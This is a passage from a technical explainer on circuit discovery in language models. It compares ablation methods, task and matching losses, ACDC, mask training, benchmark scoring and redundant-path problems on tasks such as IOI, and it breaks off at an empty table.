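| Counterfactual | $\{a\}$, $d = 4.5$, total 0.021 | $\{a, c\}$, $d = 2.5$, total 0.020 |

With counterfactual activations, both losses leave $b$ out of the circuit, although $b$ still adds 1 to the output. This is reasonable for explaining why the model's answer changes when the names are swapped, since $b$ plays no part in that, but the circuit only partly explains why $d$ is 2.5.

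With counterfactual activations, the matching loss keeps $c$. Under zero ablation, removing both $b$ and $c$ left the clean output unchanged because their contributions cancelled. With counterfactual activations, $b$'s contribution is always present, and switching off $c$ raises $d$ by 2, which no other component can offset. The task loss leaves out $c$ under both replacements.

With counterfactual activations, the best masks are still $\{a\}$ for the task loss and $\{a, c\}$ for the matching loss when the loss covers both prompts and each supplies the replacement activations for the other. With zeros as the replacement activations, adding the second prompt changed the best mask under both losses.

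Mean ablation over the two prompts selects the same circuits as counterfactual ablation, but by a smaller margin. Switching off $c$ moves its contribution only from −1 to 0, so $\{a\}$ has a matching total of 0.037, still above 0.020 for $\{a, c\}$. Under the matching loss, $c$ stays in the circuit only while the penalty per component is below 0.027, compared with 0.084 for counterfactual ablation.

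### Choosing the constant that does the least damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes another option, which is to learn the replacement. Li and Janson observe that ablation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information. This may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining activations and put the model in a state that never arose in training. Researchers usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

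A constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so any constant deletes everything a part knows about it. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore choose the constant that does the least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{k\leftarrow a}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $M_{k\leftarrow a}(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with part $k$'s activation set to $a$. They call this optimal ablation. It can't do worse on average than zeros, a mean or activations from an unrelated prompt. Zeros and a mean are themselves constants. If the replacement is random but independent of $x$, its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual activations, because they come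 from a prompt chosen to resemble $x$ and can still carry information about it.

No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When they train a mask, they learn the constants and switches together. ACDC can't easily do the same because the best constants depend on which other parts are off, so it would have to learn new ones for every edge it tests.

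On IOI, the KL divergence for the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component, and two-thirds of the damage from using its mean, came from the choice of constant rather than from losing the component's information. The divergence under optimal ablation was 88.9% of that under counterfactual activations, and the two methods ranked the components in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.907).

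Optimal ablation's advantage over counterfactual ablation was larger for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best when ablating with activations from a random prompt in the dataset.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation also evaluates circuits better, because it ranks manual circuits more highly. Under the other methods, a search could find IOI circuits with fewer edges than Wang and colleagues' manual circuit and a KL divergence 84 to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the manual one. This supports their method if the manual circuit is close to correct, but Miller and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it is.

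The lower KL divergences don't by themselves show that these circuits are more faithful to what the model does. The constants were trained to reproduce the model's output, and each is a whole vector of numbers, so they can replace some of the computation the circuit would otherwise have to do. In the extreme case, where the toy model's dataset contains only the clean prompt, constants that add up to 2.5 match the model perfectly with all three components off. With both prompts in the dataset, no constants can do that, and the best mask is $\{a, c\}$ with a constant of 1 in place of $b$. Li and Janson's IOI prompts use many names, so a constant can't supply the right one, but it can still supply anything that is true of all the prompts, such as that a name comes next.

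### Compiled models with known circuits

Researchers can check which edges a method recovers if they know the correct circuit in advance. Conmy and colleagues did this with two tiny transformers that a tool called Tracr compiled from programs. One computes, at each position in a list, the proportion of items so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

Each method's score is an area under a curve (AUC) that measures how well the method separated the circuit's edges from the rest, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The table shows the scores for ACDC and for the paper's version of subnetwork probing, the mask-training method. For the language tasks, the reference circuits come from earlier manual studies.

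| Task | ACDC, counterfactual | ACDC, zero | Mask training, counterfactual | Mask training, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Compiled: reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when the masked-out parts received zeros, but it did poorly on both when they received counterfactual activations. One reason is that the compiled programs use information that is the same for every input. To reverse a list, for example, the model needs each item's position, and the first position is the same in every list. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the counterfactual inputs, because otherwise they recovered none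 of the components that depend only on position.

Miller and colleagues attributed the poor scores to a mismatch between the reference circuits and the search. The reference circuits contained the edges needed for full performance under zero ablation, but the search used counterfactual activations, which supply some of the necessary information whether or not an edge is in the circuit. They redefined the reference circuits as the edges needed with counterfactual activations. They also changed two of the three methods, including mask training, to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

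The same reasoning may help explain why zeros did worse on the language tasks. Earlier researchers had found or tested the reference circuits for these tasks using means or activations from other prompts, so a search with zeros again had a different target from the reference. The AUC therefore partly measures whether the search and the reference used the same kind of ablation.

The mismatch doesn't explain everything, though, because zeros also gave a higher KL divergence on Docstring, and that measure doesn't depend on a reference circuit. When ACDC optimised the logit difference using counterfactual activations, it found a 98-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.67. With zeros and the same threshold, it found a 177-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 3.35.

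### Matching a behaviour the network doesn't have

Conmy and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find circuits in a network that lacks the behaviour. They started with a two-layer transformer without MLPs that had learned induction, which means continuing a repeated phrase by copying what followed it the first time. They then made a version without the behaviour, the reset network, by permuting the query, key and value matrices in each layer along the head dimension. This disrupts the network's computations but leaves general properties, such as the average size of its activations, mostly unchanged.

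They then searched the reset network for circuits, using the usual KL divergence loss but taking the target outputs from the original trained network instead of the reset one. As with the masks over random weights, any success on the reset network would have to come from the search.

Every method achieved a much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset network, so all of them were detecting something produced by training. But mask training also lowered the divergence on the reset network when the masked-out parts received zeros and, to a lesser extent, when they received counterfactual activations. A method that ranks heads by their gradients could also fit the reset network when it used zeros. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

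The experiment shows that mask training can construct a behaviour even when the loss is a KL divergence. It is less clear how far this applies to an ordinary matching loss, whose target is the network's own output. Here the network already has the behaviour, and the danger is that the mask will reproduce it in a different way than the network does.

Setting masked-out parts to zero may make fitting easier because closing switches can then adjust the biases of later parts. Closing a switch removes a part's constant output as well as the information that varies between prompts. With counterfactual activations, closing a switch changes only what differs between the two prompts.

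### When zeros give smaller circuits

The replication of Gao and colleagues' pruning method fits this explanation. The researcher chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes with zeros and around 100 with means.

The circuits were small partly because the final normalisation step amplifies weak contributions to the right answer when most nodes are set to zero. To prevent this, the researcher recorded the scaling factors from the intact model and used them in the pruned one, which made the circuits much larger.

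Freezing the scaling factors didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the pronoun version of IOI, freezing them made a larger model's circuits generalise better to prompts with two names of the same gender, but made a smaller model's circuits generalise worse.

ACDC showed the opposite pattern on IOI in GPT-2. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its circuits averaged 353 edges when the removed edges received counterfactual activations, but 2,195 when they received zeros at the same threshold. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate (87.5% versus 90.75%) and varied more when the order of the search changed. Across the runs with zeros, ACDC selected 6,951 different edges, but only 302 appeared in every circuit.

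The difference in objectives may explain why zeros enlarged the circuits in Chen and colleagues' experiment and shrank them in the replication. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with KL divergence from the intact model as the objective, so when zeros removed the background that all IOI prompts share, the circuit needed extra edges to restore it. The replication scored only the right answer, so its circuits could do without most of that background. But the experiments also differed in their search methods, models and whether they ablated nodes or edges, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

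### Should a circuit work alone?

Yu and colleagues believe that a circuit should be able to do its task with everything else set to zero. They distinguish pruning, which removes a part's output, from patching, which replaces it with a mean or an activation from another input. They think patched activations retain so much of the original information that a test using them is too lenient.

They took circuits that ACDC had found by patching in GPT-2 small and ran them with everything else at zero. For comparison, they trained edge masks of similar size with zeros from the start, using an objective that also included a term for completeness. They measured accuracy on three tasks:

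| Task | ACDC circuit | Mask trained with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| IOI | 51.6% | 100% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 96.6% |

Yu and colleagues say that such circuits often perform near randomly. That is accurate for IOI, where guessing would give 50%, and the circuit for factual questions answered almost none correctly. The agreement circuit still worked fairly well.

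To show how much patching leaves unchanged, they compared the activations passed along each edge on the original and counterfactual prompts. For IOI, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.996. When they replaced the counterfactual prompt with a completely different sentence, it was only 0.597. They conclude that a patched edge may still carry substantial information about the task.

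High similarity doesn't show that the edge carries information about the answer, though. Suppose an activation has a value of 10 in a direction common to all IOI prompts and 0.5 in the direction that tells the model which name to choose. Reversing the sign of the 0.5 reverses the information about the answer, yet the original and changed activations have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Counterfactual prompts are supposed to preserve everything except the contrast, so we should expect a similarity close to 1 if they work as intended.

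An ACDC circuit's failure when run by itself is therefore weak evidence that it contains the wrong parts. The search could leave out anything that the counterfactual prompt supplied, and the test with zeros removed all of that at once. But researchers can't claim that a circuit does IOI by itself if it scores 51.6% without its patched activations.

The main argument against requiring isolation is that zeros push activations outside their normal range. A circuit could then fail because later parts received abnormal inputs, even if it included everything specific to the task. Li and Janson found that most of the damage from zeroing a typical component is avoidable, which supports this concern.

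Yu and colleagues reject the argument. They attribute the noisy results that Wang and colleagues reported with zero ablation to how Wang and colleagues found their circuit. Yu and colleagues' circuits at least show that GPT-2 can work with about 97% of its edges set to zero. However, training had already selected these circuits for the conditions they were tested under, as with Gao and colleagues' sufficiency check. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method and found two nearly separate IOI circuits, which is a reason for caution.

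For IOI, Yu and colleagues' circuit kept every MLP layer, and it kept more heads than ACDC's circuit in the lower layers but fewer in the middle and upper layers. Removing their circuit's heads from the model one layer at a time reduced accuracy more than removing ACDC's in most layers, especially the lower ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that patching had missed essential components.

The lower layers may well be essential, but they could be doing work that every IOI prompt needs equally, such as recognising that a word is a name. A counterfactual prompt supplies the results of any work that doesn't depend on the particular names, so ACDC can omit the parts that do it, much as the toy model's circuits omit $b$. Whether such parts belong in the IOI circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to explain how GPT-2 produces the name from scratch or how it chooses between two names. Chen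 and colleagues use "circuit" for a subgraph that has a causal role within the full model, and "sheaf" for one that must also work alone.

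## The two objectives compared with everything else held fixed

Studies that use a task loss usually differ from those that use a matching loss in other ways too, such as the search method, the replacement activations or the model. Chen and colleagues came close to changing only the loss. They trained Edge Pruning masks on GPT-2 with the method's usual loss, KL divergence from the intact model, and then with cross-entropy on the task answer. They repeated both with different random seeds and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

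| | IOI, task loss | IOI, matching loss | Docstring, task loss | Docstring, matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overlap between two runs | 0.064 | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.344 |
| Average edges per circuit | 320 | 499 | 1,749 | 3,428 |
| Edges found in every run | 35 | 226 | 329 | 1,570 |
| Edges found in any run | 644 | 787 | 3,241 | 5,512 |
| Accuracy | 98.65% | 96.95% | 99.75% | 88.25% |

The matching loss produced circuits that were more consistent but larger and less accurate. Chen and colleagues kept only IOI prompts that GPT-2 gets right, so when the matching-loss circuits get 3% of these prompts wrong, they are failing to match the model rather than copying its mistakes. Because of this filtering, the two losses differ on IOI only in how they treat the model's confidence and the rest of the vocabulary.

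The experiment did not hold circuit size fixed, even though Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) trains towards a target size. The penalty for missing the target counts only the switches on edges. The switches on nodes can remove more edges, so the final size can depend on the loss.

### Is the matching loss more stable or just less selective?

One explanation for the greater overlap is that a matching loss identifies the mechanism more precisely, because fewer circuits can reproduce a whole distribution than can pick the right name. Another is that the matching-loss circuits all keep the same edges for predicting other words, and these edges have little to do with IOI. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation and consider the stability only apparent.

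Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but the effect is small. Two random sets of 320 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges would overlap by about 0.005, and two random sets of 499 by about 0.008. For circuits of the Docstring sizes, the figures are 0.028 and 0.056. Chance therefore explains almost none of the difference on IOI and about an eighth of it on Docstring.

It matters more whether the extra edges are the same in every run. Suppose we enlarge the task-loss circuits to the size of the matching-loss ones, either by adding random edges to each or by adding the same edges to all of them. If we treat every circuit as having the average size, the lowest overlap would change as follows:

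| | Task loss | Random edges added | Same edges added | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.064 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.340 |
| Docstring | 0.109 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.344 |

Random additions would lower the overlap, so size alone can't explain the increase. But a shared set of extra edges could explain most of the increase on IOI and all of it on Docstring. On IOI, some of the other edges must also have become more consistent, since even identical additions would raise the overlap only to 0.28.

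This calculation doesn't show what the shared edges do, but the replacement activations rule out some possibilities. Edge Pruning replaces the activations on removed edges with counterfactual ones, so under either loss the size penalty removes any edge that carries the same information on both prompts. The extra edges must therefore carry something that differs between the prompts, such as which names appear, and can't be there just to make the model predict a name.

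That information could still matter mainly for other words, such as "him" and "her", whose probabilities may depend on the names' genders. But it could also be part of how GPT-2 predicts one name over the other. The heads that lower the right name's score depend on which names are present, and there is a reason to keep those heads under a matching loss that doesn't apply under a task loss.

An experiment could separate these explanations by restricting the KL divergence to the two names and keeping the same number of edges as in the task-loss runs. If the overlap stayed high, matching the rest of the vocabulary could not be the cause. If it fell to the task-loss level, the extra stability would probably have come from matching other words or from the larger circuits. Training task-loss circuits with 499 edges would help tell those two apart. Researchers could also ablate, in the intact model,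 the edges that appear in every matching-loss run but in no task-loss run. If those edges belong to the IOI mechanism, ablating them should change the model's preference between the names, not just its predictions of other words.

The lowest overlap also makes the task-loss runs look more scattered than they were. Two circuits of 320 edges with an overlap of 0.064 would together contain about 600 different edges, and all the task-loss runs combined used only 644. The other runs must therefore have drawn nearly all their edges from those 600.

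A task loss also does not always produce such low overlap. When Chen and colleagues used their main mask-training method with a task loss and changed only the random seed, they reported two IOI circuits with an overlap of 0.185. That method's zero ablation, larger circuits or completeness penalty could have raised the overlap.

### Recovering published circuits with each objective

Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits they found with circuits that earlier researchers had published, rather than with each other. They ran ACDC, mask training and a method that ranks parts by their gradients, first with the KL divergence and then with each task's own metric. That metric was the logit difference for IOI and Docstring, and for Greater-Than it was the total probability of the valid two-digit numbers minus that of the invalid ones. Like a task loss, these metrics can reward a circuit for favouring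 the right answer more strongly than the model does, although they aren't cross-entropies.

The table gives the AUC scores for recovering the published edges with counterfactual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Mask training, KL | Mask training, task metric | Gradient ranking, KL | Gradient ranking, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
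| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

ACDC did much better with the KL divergence than with the task metric on IOI and Greater-Than. The KL divergence made a clear difference to mask training only on IOI, and the gradient ranking did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. One likely reason is that when ACDC uses the logit difference, its early deletions can distort its later ones, whereas a gradient ranking scores every part at once.

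ACDC failed on Greater-Than mostly because it missed the published edges between components. It had found many of the right components. When Conmy and colleagues scored it on nodes instead of edges, it reached 0.766 with the task metric and 0.890 with the KL divergence.

The choice of replacement activations can also reverse the result. When the replacements were zeros, mask training on Greater-Than scored 0.163 with the KL divergence and 0.639 with the task metric. On IOI, the KL divergence still scored slightly higher, at 0.486 against 0.393, though both scores were below chance.

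#### The Docstring exception

Conmy and colleagues describe Docstring as the one task where the KL divergence did not work well, and say ACDC did better there with the task metric. The recovery scores only weakly support this. With counterfactual activations, ACDC scored slightly higher using the KL divergence. Mask training scored only 0.005 higher using the task metric. When removed parts were set to zero, ACDC did score higher using the task metric, but only by 0.929 to 0.906.

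They also compared individual circuits in the small attention-only transformer they used for this task:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

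The circuit that ACDC found with the logit difference is much better than the 34-edge circuit it found with the KL divergence, even when both are measured by KL divergence, but it is also nearly three times as large. The 258-edge circuit, also found with the KL divergence, has an even lower KL divergence. Across these three ACDC circuits, the larger ones match the model's outputs better whichever metric ACDC used, so we can learn little about the metrics themselves from this comparison.

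#### How good are the reference circuits?

When everything outside the published Docstring circuit receives counterfactual activations, the circuit's average logit difference is −1.6, meaning it usually gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. A search could therefore recover this circuit perfectly and still fail to explain how the model gets the right answer. The researchers who proposed the circuit's edges had no software for testing them individually.

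Conmy and colleagues had to make their own choices when they converted the other published circuits into lists of edges. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had described links between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which gave a circuit with 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many connections from early layers because these would have made up more than half of the circuit. They warn that these reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones.

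Small differences in the recovery scores therefore mean little. The large drops for ACDC are stronger evidence, though on IOI some of the drop may come from the negative heads, which the published circuit includes.

### Why ACDC misses the negative heads

When ACDC maximises a score $S$, such as the logit difference, it compares the current circuit $H$ with the circuit $H_{\text{new}}$ that lacks one more edge. It deletes the edge for good if

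$$S(H) - S(H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a positive threshold. If an edge works against the right answer, removing it raises the score and makes the left side negative. That is below every positive threshold, so ACDC deletes the edge however small $\tau$ is. This fits Conmy and colleagues' finding that ACDC never recovered the negative heads at any threshold when it maximised the logit difference.

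ACDC deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence $D$ by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $D(H_{\text{new}}) - D(H) < \tau$. Removing a negative head can increase the divergence, so a low enough threshold can keep the head. In the toy model with counterfactual activations, removing $c$ from the full model increases the KL divergence by 0.084, while removing $a$ increases it by 2.12. Any threshold between these values keeps $a$ and deletes $c$. This is consistent with the very low threshold that ACDC needed to find GPT-2's negative heads.

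Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the direction of the change and deletes an edge only if

$$|S(H_{\text{new}}) - S(H)| < \tau$$

In the toy model, removing $c$ raises the logit difference by 2, so this rule would keep $c$ at any threshold up to 2. But on IOI, it was much worse at recovering the published circuit than the KL divergence, and worse even than maximising the logit difference. The rule depends only on how much each deletion changes the score, without comparing that score with the intact model's.

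### Separate scores for performance and distance

A benchmark can reward either goal after the search is over. *MIB* does this with its circuit performance ratio (CPR) and circuit-model distance (CMD). Both depend on $m$, the difference in logits between the original prompt's correct answer and the counterfactual prompt's. For a circuit $C$, the benchmark calculates

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

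where $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated, so $f = 1$ means the same logit difference as the full network. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. If $f$ is at most 1 for all of a method's circuits, its CMD is 1 minus its CPR. This relationship fails only when some circuits have $f > 1$, meaning that they favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

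The CMD is a narrower test than a matching loss because it compares only one logit difference. A circuit can have a perfect CMD even if it gives the wrong probabilities for all the other words.

#### Choosing circuits for each score

The benchmark also uses different rules to select edges for the two scores. Some methods give each edge a positive or negative importance. For the CPR, the benchmark keeps the edges with the highest values, which puts harmful edges last, while for the CMD it keeps those with the largest absolute values, so strongly harmful edges are included early.

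In the toy model with counterfactual activations, restoring $a$ adds 5 to the logit difference, restoring $b$ adds nothing, and restoring $c$ subtracts 2. Ranking them by value, largest first, gives the order $a$, $b$, $c$, with $f$ equal to 1.67, 1.67 and 1 at the three sizes. Ranking them by absolute value gives the order $a$, $c$, $b$, with $f$ equal to 1.67, 1 and 1. The first order has a higher CPR and the second has a lower CMD, although both use the same importance scores.

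The same thing happens in GPT-2, where one gradient-based method had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI. These scores must come from different series of circuits, because the CMD of a single series is at least as large as the gap between its CPR and 1. The method measured both helpful and harmful edges, and the selection rule determined whether the circuit outperformed the model or matched it.

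*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the CMD can penalize methods for correctly finding harmful components. Harmful components with large absolute scores enter the circuit early and reduce $f$. In the toy model, adding $c$ after $a$ improves the CMD because it lowers $f$ from 1.67 to 1. But a circuit with $c$ alone would have an $f$ of −0.67, which is further from 1 than an empty circuit's. The objection therefore applies when a harmful component enters before the helpful components it normally offsets.

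#### How a mask trained to match the model scores

The benchmark includes one mask-learning method, uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson introduced. The benchmark's authors trained it with the KL divergence and counterfactual activations. It estimates the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit, and these estimates are never negative, so both selection rules give the same circuits. The authors ran it in three settings, where its ranks among ten methods and variants were:

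| Setting | CMD | Rank on CMD | CPR | Rank on CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | tied for 2nd | 0.97 | 5th |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.03 | 3rd | 0.98 | 4th |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.20 | 6th | 1.17 | 1st |

On IOI, the method ranked higher for matching the model than for performing the task. *MIB* describes its less competitive task-performance score (CPR) as unsurprising, since the loss trains the mask to preserve the model's behaviour. But the order reversed on the multiple-choice task, which asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt. There, the circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than the model did, despite the matching loss.

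This may have happened because the KL divergence is insensitive to the logit difference when the model is very confident. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's logit is higher by 5 in the model and by 6 in the circuit. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but $f$ is 1.2 if the fully ablated network gives both answers equal logits. Qwen-2.5 answers every question in this task correctly, so it may often be that confident. The dataset is also small, with 110 training questions and 50 in the public test set, so some of the reversal could be noise.

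The way the benchmark combines circuit sizes also affects these results. It tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the results with straight lines. About 80% of the area comes from circuits that keep at least a fifth of the edges. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 have a CPR of 0.25, the same score a method would get if its circuits failed at every size up to half the edges and only the full model worked. Edge Pruning's IOI circuits keep between 1 and 3% of the edges, a range that contributes very little to either score.

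The benchmark does not include a version of uniform gradient sampling trained with a task loss. Its results therefore show how a mask trained to match the model does on each score, but not how much of that performance is due to the loss.

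## When matching the outputs still picks the wrong circuit

Two circuits can match a model's outputs equally well and describe different computations. Both then have the same matching loss, so the size penalty or the random starting point determines which one training returns. The simplest case is a model that can compute the same result in two ways.

### Redundant paths

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the connections into a component as logic gates. Suppose component $B$ receives edges from $A_1$ and $A_2$. There are three possibilities:

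- In an AND gate, $B$ affects the output only if both edges are intact.
- In an OR gate, $B$ keeps its effect as long as either edge is intact.
- In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately, so removing one weakens $B$'s effect and removing both eliminates it.

A sparse mask will normally keep only one edge of an OR gate. Suppose that losing both edges raises the loss by $D$ and that the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ per edge kept. Keeping both edges adds $2\lambda$ to the total, keeping one adds $\lambda$, and keeping neither adds $D$. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and $D$, the best mask keeps exactly one edge, and it doesn't matter which. A model with ten such gates would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally good masks. A task loss has the same problem, because removing one edge doesn't change the model's answer either.

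Methods that rank edges by their gradients do even worse. While both edges of an OR gate are open, closing either one changes almost nothing, so both get scores near zero and the ranking leaves both out. Mask training and ACDC can keep one of the two, because once they close one edge, closing the other changes the output. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that mask training and ACDC recover OR gates partially and gradient rankings miss them entirely.

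Their remedy is to search in two directions. The matching losses described so far use noising, which runs the network on the original prompt and gives the edges outside the circuit counterfactual activations. Denoising swaps the prompts, so the network runs on the counterfactual prompt, the edges outside the circuit receive activations from the original, and the target is the intact model's output on the counterfactual prompt. Noising therefore looks for the fewest edges that can produce the original answer, while denoising looks for the fewest that can change it.

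Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The table gives the value of $B$, with the smallest circuit that reaches the target in bold:

| Edges in the circuit | OR, noising (target 1) | OR, denoising (target 0) | AND, noising (target 1) | AND, denoising (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| one | **1** | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| both | 1 | **0** | **1** | 0 |

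Denoising finds both edges of the OR gate but only one edge of the AND gate. An ADDER gate needs both edges with either noising or denoising. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore run a discovery method both ways and combine the two circuits. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This avoids testing every combination of edges, which quickly becomes infeasible.

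To check the labels, they removed one or two edges of the same type from a component in GPT-2 small and measured the change in KL divergence on IOI. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing a second edge did substantially more damage. This pattern matches the labels, but the OR result partly follows from how the labels are assigned. An edge is labeled OR because the noising search could drop it, so removing it alone should have little effect.

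The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include some ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be mislabelled as AND. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the two circuits about the same number of edges.

### Counting the circuits in a tiny network

Several circuits can pass the same test because of redundancy, or because ablation can create a computation that the intact model never performs. In a small enough network, researchers can count every circuit that passes.

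In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, with 18 connections in total. With the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. The full network also computes XOR perfectly, so scoring the circuits against its answers would have selected the same 85.

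They then tried to explain what each circuit computes by looking, layer by layer, for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But such minor differences are unlikely to explain all of it. In a similar experiment with two neurons per hidden layer, many of the circuits that passed were not contained in one another, so they were not just larger and smaller versions of one circuit.

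Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even counting only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

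A stricter comparison than accuracy might help, because two circuits can produce the same 0 or 1 output from different logits. In the similar experiment, researchers also compared the leading circuits on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range. These tests could not separate the top two circuits when the network had been trained with noise. For the network trained without noise, one circuit did better on the noisy inputs and another on the out-of-range ones.

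Matching a language model's whole output should rule out many more circuits, judging by the counting argument in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in larger models, but they argue that someone would need to show why. In their larger example, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

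### Circuits that suit the replacements

The wrong circuit can score best, and this is harder to notice than a tie, where the researcher at least knows that the score hasn't determined which circuit is right. It can happen because the parts inside a circuit still take input from the parts outside it. When a researcher replaces the outside activations, the inside parts compute something different from what they compute in the intact model.

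For example, suppose a model's logit difference is $3g + q$, where component $p$ computes $3g$ from a signal $g$ that another part supplies. In the intact model, $g = 1$ and $q = 1$, so the logit difference is 4 and $p$ contributes three quarters of it. Now suppose the circuit has room for only $p$ or $q$, the other contributes zero, and the replacement for $g$ is 0.2. With only two possible answers, the results are:

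| Circuit | Logit difference, $g = 0.2$ | KL divergence | Logit difference, $g = 1$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.6 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.01 |
| $q$ | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |

With the replacement, the KL divergence favours $q$, because $q$ doesn't depend on $g$. With the original signal restored, it favours $p$.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in the inputs "context distortion". They wanted to know how often it leads researchers to choose the worse of two circuits.

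#### Testing the score on circuits of equal size

They gave each circuit two scores. The first, $F$, is the negative of its average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts. The second, $Q$, is how often its top answer agrees with the intact model's on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counts how often the circuit predicts a valid year.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher agreement and $W$ is the other, the KL divergence misranks the pair when

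$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Both circuits in a pair have the same size. To calculate $F$, Geng and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (resampling), means or zeros. They always used resampling for $Q$.

The first test of the score used no discovery algorithm, so a poor search can't explain the errors it found. Each circuit in the test was a known circuit with some of its parts swapped for the same number of parts from outside it. On four language-model tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and completing acronyms), the KL divergence misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits under resampling.

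They then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits that each method found. Two of the methods, EAP and EAP-IG, rank edges by their gradients, and Edge-SP trains a mask over edges. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the four tasks, with the average loss in agreement in percentage points in brackets:

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
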